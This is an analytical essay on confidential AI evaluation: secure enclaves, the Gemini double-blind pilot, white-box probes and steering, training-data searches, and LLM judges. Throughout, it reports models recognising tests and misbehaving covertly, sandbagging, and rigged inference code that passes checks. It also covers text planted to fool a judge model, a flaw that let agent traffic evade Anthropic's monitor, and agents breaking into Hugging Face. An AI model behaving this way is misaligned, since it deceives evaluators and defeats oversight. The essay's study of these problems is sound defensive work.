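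The same arrangement can confine the developer's inference code. The host program passes the code a question, accepts an answer, and gives it no other connection. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype does roughly half of this by running the auditor's code in a sandbox. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* describes a similar approach in which the enclave checks a secret program against the data owner's privacy rules without exposing the program's code.

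Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A party only has to read the host program, the code in the enclave that controls what the rest of the code can access and what leaves the enclave. The host program can be short and public. This seems the best of the answers considered here, because it protects both sides without requiring either to guess what the other's hidden code does. However, a mistake in the host program could expose both parties' secrets at once.

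Even a test that contains only questions and no code can reveal secrets. An inspector could ask the model to repeat the confidential instructions that the developer places before each conversation. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to very little information, such as a pass or a fail. They also consider showing the developer more of the tests, but acknowledge that this would make cheating easier.

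Denying access to the weights also rules out some useful tests. Trask and colleagues note that some high-stakes evaluations need direct access, for example to read or steer the model's internal activity as it runs. A host program could offer some of these operations, but each addition would expose more information to the hidden test code.

None of these measures guarantees that the result is true. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score. A hidden line of inference code could add a large number to the score of whichever word begins a refusal. The model would then refuse all 1,000 questions and pass claim (a). Because the line uses only addition and sends nothing out, it would get past both an allow-list and a host program that only monitors outgoing data.

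To prevent this, the developer has to commit to its inference code as well as its weights, and use the same code to answer customers. A line of code that refused every request would then ruin the product. To cheat, a developer would need code that recognises tests and behaves normally the rest of the time, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

The developer could also train that behaviour into the weights, and then even someone who read every line of the code would not find it. Petrie and colleagues say that making evaluations robust against models trained to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. Hardware could perhaps help show that no such training took place, but they expect this to be very difficult without giving up privacy. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from preparing its model for them, but the developer could still train the model to recognise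 what tests usually look like. A secret test should therefore also resemble ordinary use.

### The Gemini pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first for a proprietary model of this class. Two inspectors tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first, using questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

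MLCommons took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, its safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share the questions widely even within its own working groups.

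The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory (a feature Intel calls TDX) and one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave. If each weight takes two bytes and the H100 held all of them, the model has fewer than 40 billion weights, so outsiders can get a hint about a proprietary design from the description of the machine.

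OpenMined's open-source program PySyft managed the exchange. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, the inspector gathers its questions and test code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
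3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. For ordinary questions and answers, they can simply name a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with redactions if it wants them.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code, with confirmation from syft-restrict that the hidden lines stay within the allow-list. It reviews the code and approves or rejects it.
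7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed.

Here the secret files may already be in the enclave while the code is being reviewed, whereas in the 2024 rehearsal they moved only after everyone had approved the code. During the review, their safety depends on PySyft refusing to run anything that lacks both approvals.

Google and MLCommons had launched a service based on related technology earlier the same month. It tests medical AI models on patient records without exposing the records or the models' code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). Hospitals that use it are in much the same position as AVERI, because they must let someone else's secret code run on data they cannot release.

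### How far the pilot solved the dilemma

The pilot did not fully carry out step 6. An allow-list works only if the hidden code consists of calls to public functions, and Gemini's inference code also used proprietary Google functions. Trask and colleagues judged that replacing these would take too much engineering work for this project, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor have the software check it against a list. They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

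This gap affected AVERI more than Google. The weights stayed on Google's cloud, where AVERI could reach them only through the enclave. Keeping AVERI's questions from Google was harder, and some of the code that handled those questions was Google's and had not been read.

Google's model server received the questions through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine, so it could answer them without a network connection. Trask and colleagues do not report whether the enclave prevented the server from opening one. A host program of the kind Baker and colleagues suggest would have addressed this concern, because AVERI could then have skipped reading Google's code and checked only that the code could not send data out.

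The setup had two other weaknesses. First, nobody but Google can compile the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get the expected hash, which Google publishes, because each build also takes in private signing keys. Outsiders have, however, validated the build process. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.

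The public announcements contain stronger claims. Isaac and colleagues state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. There is no sign that Google tried to see them, and a company that did so would risk its reputation for very little gain. The questions were certainly safer than in an ordinary test through Google's online interface. But AVERI's assurance rested partly on Google's honesty, which a double-blind evaluation is supposed to make unnecessary.

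Trask and colleagues hope that enclaves will also help with tests of highly capable models, for example in hacking. They speculate that if such a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. This conflicts with their own example of the administrator who logs in and changes a program after the enclave has reported its hash. A model that broke out of its test software might do the same. Stopping it would require more monitoring while the enclave runs.

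### What left the enclave

The descriptions of the pilot differ on what the inspector received. In Trask and colleagues' diagram of their method, the enclave computes the results and sends the evaluator aggregate figures. But in their account of the experiment, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff evaluated them. They could not have evaluated the answers from aggregate figures, so the full answers almost certainly left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI marked them elsewhere. The diagram seems to show the general method, and the published descriptions do not settle what the inspector received in the Singapore test.

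Marking the answers on the inspector's own computers made the problem easier. The marking rules never entered the enclave, so the developer had no hidden marking code to worry about, and Premise 2 hardly applied. But the developer had to let every answer out. Google lost little by this, because customers could already question Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as much as they liked. For an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, the answers might be secret or dangerous. The marking would then have to take place inside the enclave, and the problem of hidden test code would return. The pilot did not try marking inside the enclave.

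Neither the technical report nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give any scores. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but its section on the experiment describes only the setup and omits how many questions AVERI asked and how long the run took. The participants wrote the report themselves. The report is good evidence that a large developer's lawyers and engineers will agree to such a test, which nobody had shown before, but it doesn't show how safely Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite behaves.

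Getting that agreement seems to have been most of the work. Trask and colleagues now see legal contracts and code review as the main obstacle, ahead of computing cost. Like participants in the 2024 rehearsal before them, they would like the procedure to become as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. Short, public host programs would help, because inspectors could review a program once and reuse it for many models, whereas each developer's inference code needs a new review whenever it changes.

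Cheaper tests would also make a public log of every run more important, because a developer can publish only its best score even when the test questions are secret. Trask and colleagues describe a case in which one leading lab tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result.

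## Checks that read the model's internal activity

The inspectors in the Gemini pilot sent questions and read the answers. Such a test can mislead if the model recognises it, and some models seem to recognise tests without being trained to. An inspector who sees only the answers has no good way to tell whether this changed how many were harmful. Some researchers therefore want the inspector's code to read, and sometimes change, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

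### Models that recognise a test

A model's ability to tell a test from real use is usually called "evaluation awareness". The written reasoning of recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta has included speculation about being in a test, according to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint post by AVERI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception.

In a project with OpenAI, it measured how much this speculation affects behaviour. OpenAI's o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the researchers edited that text. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions, in which the model hides what it is doing, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If harmful answers rose in the same proportion as in the first experiment, a model that gave 31 harmful answers in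 the test for claim (a) would give about 57 in ordinary use, exceeding the limit of 50. This is only an illustration, since the experiment covered one model and a different kind of misbehaviour.

To look for awareness that Claude Mythos Preview did not mention in its written reasoning, Anthropic used tools that interpret the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each piece of text. These tools showed awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned it 0.8% of the time. With a newer method that translates activations into sentences, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it.

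These rates depend on the tools' accuracy, which nobody can check against an independent record of what a model "recognised". A tool might react to any text that looks like an exam. Better evidence comes from experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in which certain kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common after Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness.

Models sometimes behave differently when they are aware of being tested, and their answers alone don't show when this happens. That is reason enough for an inspector to check internal activity too. Apollo Research goes further, concluding that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every test based on answers alone. The evidence it cites doesn't support so strong a claim, and Apollo Research would itself benefit from deeper access.

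Hidden abilities are another reason to look inside a model. Suppose a developer says that it removed its model's knowledge of nerve agents, and the model answers every question about them with "I don't know". Training may have removed the knowledge, or it may only have taught the model not to express it. An inspector could fine-tune a copy (train it a little further) on examples of helpful answers that contain no chemistry. If the copy then explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer's training had not removed the knowledge.

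### What the inspector's code can read or change

A language model passes its input through a series of layers. Let h be the list of activations that one layer hands to the next. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. An inspector's code could work with these numbers in several ways:

- It could run a probe, a small classifier that computes s = w·h + b and reports whether s is above some limit. The inspector finds w and b by training the probe on examples, such as prompts that do and do not look like tests.
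- It could steer the model by replacing h with h + αv while the model runs. The direction v is often the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, and α sets how strongly to push. A negative α suppresses whatever v represents.
- It could compute gradients, which measure how much a score would change if some other number changed slightly. Gradients with respect to the input show which words an answer depended on.
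- It could fine-tune a copy, which changes the weights themselves.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, sorts such operations into three levels.

| Level | What the inspector's code can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read answers, sometimes with the written reasoning; the developer may also switch off safety filters or supply a version without safety training | Faults that a well-chosen question brings out |
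| Grey-box | Read logits, probabilities and some activations; fine-tune on data of its choice | Steadier estimates, and abilities that refusals hide |
| White-box | Read and change all activations; compute gradients; fine-tune towards any objective | Hidden behaviour that no question happened to trigger |

Most outside evaluators currently get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Trask and colleagues write that those who get direct access to the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, or even to work there.

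These labels have legal consequences in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues match grey-box access to the code's phrase "the state of the art" and white-box access to "more innovative" methods. Apollo Research wants governments to write deeper access into their definition of the state of the art. The two positions overlap, because much of what Apollo Research asks for, such as fine-tuning and some reading of activations, already counts as grey-box in the three-level scheme. The main exception is steering, which Apollo Research asks for wherever the developer uses it in its own safety tests.

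Authors also use the labels differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count reading the weights and the training data as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues allow for white-box tools that work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A contract or regulation would therefore do better to list the permitted operations than to name an access level.

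### The developer's objection

Developers fear that deeper access will expose their trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues favour more access but agree that the risk is real. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, and earlier research suggests that an evaluator might recover some of its internal parameters or even its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably control these risks.

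Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to read a model's internals as a high risk for both model theft and accidental exposure. They rate ordinary questioning as a medium risk for theft and a low risk for exposure. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published their report with Google's support. The report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. One of its examples of exposure is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

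These ratings are less relevant to enclaves than they seem. Hurel and colleagues put reading activations and reading weights in a single category, and the main threat they describe there is someone copying the weights outright. In an enclave, the inspector never holds a copy that could leak online. They also give a high rating to the danger that someone with permission to change a model will plant a backdoor in it, but if the enclave erases the altered copy after the test, the change never reaches a customer. The remaining risk is that an inspector who sees activations but not weights will try to work out the weights from them, and the report doesn't rate that separately.

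### The glass-box design

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a system for that situation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, calls it a "de facto glass-box" architecture. The system is meant to detect suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that the developer has not fully removed. It builds on *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which argued that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Tlaie also co-wrote the three-level scheme and has worked on the enclave project at Pour Demain, so these works are not independent support for deeper access.

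The design has three components. The model runs in an enclave. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the inspector's code signals from inside the model without giving it the weights. These signals include activations, steering, gradients with respect to the input, and expert routing, which is the record of which specialised parts of a model handled each token (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*). A governed exit controls what leaves the enclave, to limit how much of the model anyone could extract.

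This resembles the host program that Baker and colleagues suggested for tests with hidden code, except that it offers the code much more than questions and answers. For claim (a), a check could go as follows:

1. The inspector supplies one set of prompts that look like tests and another that look like ordinary use. Its code reads the activations for both sets and computes the average difference, v.
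2. The model answers the 1,000 secret questions normally, and the program counts the harmful answers.
3. The model answers them again while the interface suppresses v.
4. The model answers them a third time while the interface suppresses a random direction of the same size, because any disturbance might change the answers.
5. The exit releases only the three counts.

If the count rises from 31 to 57 when the interface suppresses v but stays near 31 with the random direction, the inspector has good reason to think that test awareness was lowering the count. The inspector should compute v itself, because a dishonest developer could supply a direction that does nothing. This takes more work than using the developer's existing steering tools, which Apollo Research asks developers to share.

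The design also has three deployment layouts, which distribute trust differently so that as many developers as possible will take part. Whoever hosts the enclave can physically access its hardware and switch it off, so a developer worried about theft would prefer to host it, while an inspector worried about tampering would prefer that someone else host it.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying enclave technology as production-ready, but the instrumentation interface as a concrete design that someone still has to build and test. It proposes a small pilot facility as the next step. A later technical brief from Pour Demain fills part of this gap. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that it demonstrates access controls and runs an existing tool for reading activations inside an enclave. The large model in that test was GLM-5.1, whose weights are public. Like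 the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, the test therefore shows that the engineering can work, but not that a developer would accept it for a secret model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds the same gap across the field between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

### What it costs to watch a model run

Pour Demain's test used vLLM-Lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. It adds probes and steering to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. In *vLLM-Lens*, its developers measured it as 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single graphics card. It can also spread a model over many cards. GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters, ran on eight Nvidia H200s, which is a useful result in itself because the Gemini pilot used only one card.

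McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made this setup 33–38% slower, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary inference. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform used in the test, and they conclude that the approach works "well enough". They give the 33–38% range for GLM-5.1, but their table shows 33.4% for that model. The upper figure, 38.3%, seems to belong to another model that they don't name, and the times below appear to be for the unnamed model too.

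| How the model ran | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| One operation at a time, without vLLM-Lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

The gap comes from traffic between the main processor and the graphics cards. Generating one token takes hundreds of operations on a card, and the main processor normally sends each one separately. vLLM avoids most of this traffic by recording the whole sequence once, then having the card replay it with a single instruction per token. But vLLM-Lens copies out activations with Python code that runs on the main processor between layers, and a replay on the card skips that code. The tool therefore has to turn the recording off and send every operation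 separately.

An enclave makes this worse because it encrypts everything that passes between the processor and the card, while the card's own calculations run at nearly full speed. The middle row of the table supports this explanation, because sending operations one at a time causes almost all of the slowdown even without vLLM-Lens. Copying the activations therefore adds very little.

All the percentages compare a run in an enclave with the same run outside one, so they leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from switching off the recording. Ordinary vLLM without an enclave takes 0.445 seconds, while vLLM-Lens in an enclave takes 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. Switching off the recording accounts for a factor of about 3.5, and the enclave for less than 1.4. A fivefold slowdown is probably acceptable for a test of 1,000 questions, since reviewing the code is likely to take longer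 than the run, but it would make monitoring every customer's conversation much too expensive.

Better software could remove much of this slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending operations one at a time only for the layers that the inspector wants to read. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) go further in *vLLM Hook v1*, which describes a similar tool from IBM. The tool builds the copying and steering into the recording itself, with space set aside on the card for the activations. They report that it slows text generation only slightly. They did not test it in an enclave, but it removes the traffic that makes enclaves slow.

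Flexibility may be harder to achieve than speed. According to the package description of *vLLM-lens*, a user who wants a new kind of measurement has to edit the source code. This is a minor inconvenience on an ordinary computer, but in an enclave both sides have to review and approve the program again.

### Reading more and releasing less

The signals most useful to an inspector for understanding a model's behaviour also reveal the most about how the developer built it. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input by a secret table of weights, and anyone who sees enough inputs and outputs of that layer can solve for the table. Real layers are more complicated, but a full record of their activations is still far larger than the model's answers.

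The inspector's code can read this record without the inspector seeing it. Ko and colleagues demonstrate, among other uses, a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. In their sample settings for one of IBM's Granite models, the detector monitors 41 attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. For each prompt, the detector combines the activity of these heads into a single score. If only that score left the enclave, the developer would reveal very little.

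But somebody first had to find the 41 heads. Ko and colleagues treat this as a separate step, which researchers carry out with direct access to the model before they write the settings for it. Because the settings are specific to each model, an inspector can't develop a probe on a public model and use it on a secret one. The inspector has to explore the secret model inside the enclave, looking at some activations, forming a guess and trying again. Each look reveals some information, and even the list of heads reveals part of the model's layout.

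This also takes time. The European code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An automated search inside the enclave could do some of the exploring and release only the finished probe's result. It would protect the developer better than a human investigator, but it could find only the kinds of fault its programmers had thought to look for.

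## Checks on training data and internal records

Claim (b) is about the developer's files, so neither test questions nor activations can settle it. A model may have trained on a publisher's article and still never repeat a sentence of it. The inspector needs a program that searches the data itself, and what that program should do depends on what the claim means. An inspector could ask three different questions about the publisher's catalogue:

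1. Is a particular article in the data? A program can answer this by comparing text.
2. How much of the data is of a certain kind, such as news reports on the publisher's subjects? A program has to sort the documents and count them.
3. Does any document break a rule that takes judgement to apply, such as a ban on disguised copies? Someone, or some model, has to read the documents and decide.

As worded, claim (b) addresses only the first question, separately for each listed document. The publisher probably cares more about the third question, which also covers paraphrases.

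### Exact matches and disguised copies

Developers already search their training data for questions from public benchmarks, because a model trained on them scores too high. Their experience suggests how well a search for the catalogue would work.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a common method, which is to search the training data for text from benchmarks. The developers searched all their training data for 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive words, taken from 208 benchmarks, and gave rare runs more weight than common ones. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched. But the report warns that the search will not find a question that someone has paraphrased or translated. Replacing every eighth word of an article leaves no run of eight words intact, and a language model can make the 100 changes needed for an 800-word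 article in seconds.

Looser methods compare whole texts. If A and B are the sets of short fragments in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the fraction of their distinct fragments that appear in both. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking factual claims, used a fast estimate of this similarity to remove near-duplicates that scored 0.7 or more. Paraphrases still got through because they share few fragments, so *DecomposeRL* also compared embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

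Embeddings have the opposite weakness, since two unrelated texts in the same style can have similar embeddings. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used embeddings only to shortlist pairs, which a language model then judged. The developers removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data they used to refine the model after its main training. That implies a refinement set of roughly 23 million samples, which is small compared with the data for the main training.

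Such care seems rare. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed what developers of leading models had disclosed about these searches. Every method they named compared strings of text, though the release for Gemini 2.5 mentioned comparing meanings without giving details. A developer who reports finding no overlap with the catalogue may therefore have ruled out little more than word-for-word copies.

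A search by meaning also needs a rule about what counts as a copy, because two newspapers that cover the same election will publish similar articles without either copying the other. For programming exercises, *Soft Contamination* counted a more general solution as a duplicate only if it fully covered the specific one. The publisher and the developer would have to agree on their own rule before the search, because afterwards each would know which rule favoured it.

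### Searching a private dataset from outside

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined tried such a search on a non-public training set. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the project. EleutherAI hosted the set of over 200,000 documents. Most came from the web, and the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied a private collection with a lot of material on three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the respiratory virus RSV. These fairly harmless agents stood in for the dangerous pathogens that a real inspector would look for.

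The outside evaluator never had direct access to the documents. As in the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, it worked from mock data, which it used to write and test a search program. It then submitted the code through PySyft, the software that later ran the Gemini pilot. The data holder could request changes or approve the code, and after approval the code ran on the real documents.

The program ranked documents with a standard formula called TF-IDF. In its usual form, a document's score for a search term is f × log(N/n), where f is how often the term appears in the document, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. Documents that repeat a rare term therefore rank highest. The project measured precision, the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

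| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of all documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |

For RSV, this means the search returned roughly 60 documents, of which about seven were relevant, and missed another four or five relevant ones. The search did best on "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways.

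EleutherAI says the aim was only to learn whether the data contained the agents, and a recall of 0.57 can be good enough for a yes-or-no answer. If the data held ten relevant documents and the search missed each one independently, it would miss all ten only about once in 5,000 tries. If the data held only one, the search would miss it 43% of the time, and one document is enough to make claim (b) false. Low precision causes the opposite error, because a program that returned "yes" for any match to "RSV" could wrongly flag a developer whose data contained nothing relevant.

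The project could measure these rates only because it already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody knows this in a real audit, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy beforehand on their own data.

The project considered searching by meaning but did not test it. It also left for future work how an evaluator could be sure that the code ran as written on the promised data. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary, so a dishonest data holder could have swapped the documents before the search or changed the summary afterward. An enclave and a commitment to the dataset would prevent both. The project showed that an outsider can write a useful search without seeing the data, at least when the two sides cooperate.

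### Auditor in a box

A word search can't answer questions of the third kind, and letting a human expert read the files would expose them. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg et al., 2026) proposes having a language model read them inside an enclave. Two of its example questions for an AI company are whether it used certain personal data in training and whether it trains on its model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The second question matters because training on this text could teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is about to do. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists readable reasoning as one condition for developing such models safely.

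Both sides first sign a "Plan", which lists the inputs, each step of the computation, and the outputs. Each step is either ordinary code, which both sides sign word for word, or a call to a named open-weight model with agreed instructions. Each side then encrypts its private data so that only the enclave can decrypt it. For the question about chains of thought, the developer might supply its training code and the records of how it scored its model's answers. The open-weight model would then check whether any score depended on the reasoning text.

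The last step is a filter made of ordinary code, which can cut the output to one bit, a yes or a no. The filter limits what each run can release, even if the language model makes a mistake or someone tricks it into trying to copy out the files, but repeated runs release more in total.

The same design can answer questions of the second kind. In the prototype's example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what share of her conversations concerns work. The filter blocks personal details and raw text, sets a minimum group size of three, and releases only the totals. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* applies the design to safety monitoring, so an AI company can't widen what it looks for in customers' chats without a new signature from the customer.

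The prototype runs in a real enclave but is not ready to handle real secrets. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and Rinberg and colleagues note that no real adversary has tried to break it. The design also relies on three assumptions that better software engineering would not ensure: that the model is a competent judge, that it resists text written to mislead it, and that the developer supplies all the relevant records.

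### How good a judge is a language model?

The best evidence on competence comes from a similar system for checking private computer code. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) had a language model act as judge and examine the code behind 21 published computer science papers as if the code were secret. A second model, acting for the inspector, broke each of five broad questions into smaller ones. The judge searched the files and could reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

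The first two questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no". With the right papers, 37 of the 42 were "yes", and the other five answers looked correct when he inspected them.

The judge was less consistent on the other three questions, which asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. These questions concern only the code, so changing the paper should have made no difference, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which seems to count all five questions. He found that the changed answers were mostly borderline cases.

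Some mistakes were clear-cut. In one case, the system concluded that a codebase was complete and tested, but Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the codebase, reported that the source files were empty skeletons. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 answers. It is an imperfect check because it and the judge both ran on Gemini models.

A disguised copy of a news article is also likely to be a borderline case. Before relying on a judge for claim (b), the inspector should therefore mix known paraphrases into public text and count how many the judge misses and how many other articles it wrongly flags. Rinberg and colleagues have begun to build a tool for such tests into their prototype. The tool shows how different instructions change the two error rates.

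Rowstron's results may also overstate how well the kind of judge Rinberg and colleagues have in mind would perform. He used a commercial model on its maker's servers because the small open models that could run inside an enclave performed worse. The private files therefore went to the model's provider, and the enclave was only emulated. Rinberg and colleagues want an open model that both sides can examine. Their example uses a version of Google's Gemma with about 31 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it would perform as well as Rowstron's commercial model.

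The amount of text is another difficulty. Rowstron's audits took from 20 to 85 minutes each, for codebases of no more than 26 megabytes. A training set is far larger, so the judge could read only documents that a faster search had selected, as in the Nemotron project, and would not see anything that search missed.

### Text written to mislead the judge

Because the judge is an open model, the developer can run an identical copy on its own machines. It can try thousands of sentences until it finds one that makes the model output "no violation" and then plant that sentence in its files. It could also keep rewording the publisher's articles until the copy no longer detects them, which would leave no suspicious instruction to find.

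The first of Rinberg and colleagues' two main replies is that the Plan can name several models and let the enclave pick one at random, so that an attack would have to work on all of them. This overstates the protection, because an attack that works on two models out of five succeeds 40% of the time, and the developer can study all five in advance. Running all five and taking a majority vote would be stronger, since the attack would have to work on at least three.

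Their second reply is that each side can put its own secret filter in front of the judge to detect such attacks. This seems the better defence because the developer cannot practise against a filter it has never seen, but it brings back the problem of unread code. The inspector's filter could raise a false alarm whenever it finds a certain training method in the files, revealing that the developer uses it. Rinberg and colleagues would give the filter read-only access to the data and limit its output, so that it could leak only a few bits, which many developers might accept.

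The judge has to read the files, so Rowstron preserves evidence of misleading text instead of trying to keep it out. The developer commits to every file before the audit starts, and both sides sign a running hash of everything the judge reads, so a developer that plants an instruction leaves signed evidence of it. However, the developer keeps that evidence, and the judge's full reasoning is encrypted so that only the developer can read it. A court could order a company to hand both over, but a rival state would face no such pressure, so this defence suits commercial audits much better than treaties.

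### Records that nobody supplied

Even a perfect judge can assess only the records that the developer supplies. The enclave computes an answer from those records, and attestation shows that it did so correctly. But the answer would be the same whether the developer kept no other records or kept the whole catalogue separately, so neither the answer nor a commitment to the supplied records gives the inspector any information about other records.

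For training data, a full replay can close part of this gap by showing that D alone produced the weights. Most internal records have no comparable test. Apollo Research wants developers to be able to claim that their models never attempted subversion during internal use. An enclave could search every log it receives for such attempts, but it would miss any in conversations that nobody logged. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits partly by how far the auditor relies on what the company supplies. Only the highest of its four levels rules out serious deception, and the top two are not yet feasible, according to the paper.

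Rinberg and colleagues distinguish a "positive commitment", which is proof that the claimed thing is happening, from a "negative commitment", which is proof that nothing else is. (Neither is a commitment in the sense of a published hash.) They acknowledge that a Plan provides only the first. For the second, they would rely on a human evaluator who spends time inside the company, decides which questions are worth asking, and turns one of them into a Plan that releases, for instance, one bit a week. The evaluator would return periodically to check that the Plan is still connected to the company's working systems and to look for new questions.

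This division of labour is sensible, but the second proof is weaker than suggested. It relies on the evaluator having had access to the whole system, yet under the same proposal the evaluator sees only part of the company's code. The developer could also move the forbidden work elsewhere after a visit and bring it back before the next one.

### Sending people instead

The more thorough alternative is to place outside evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The evaluators could then notice omissions by comparing what the developer supplies with what they see around them. Ideally they would work there continuously.

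In the first trial of this approach, in March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure. The trial shows why the approach matters for a box that depends on a steady supply of records, because a language model that judged only the monitored traffic could have answered every question correctly and still missed the unmonitored traffic.

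Inspectors who work on site may still not get full access. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They saw that the transcripts they had received were limited and asked for a fuller set, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

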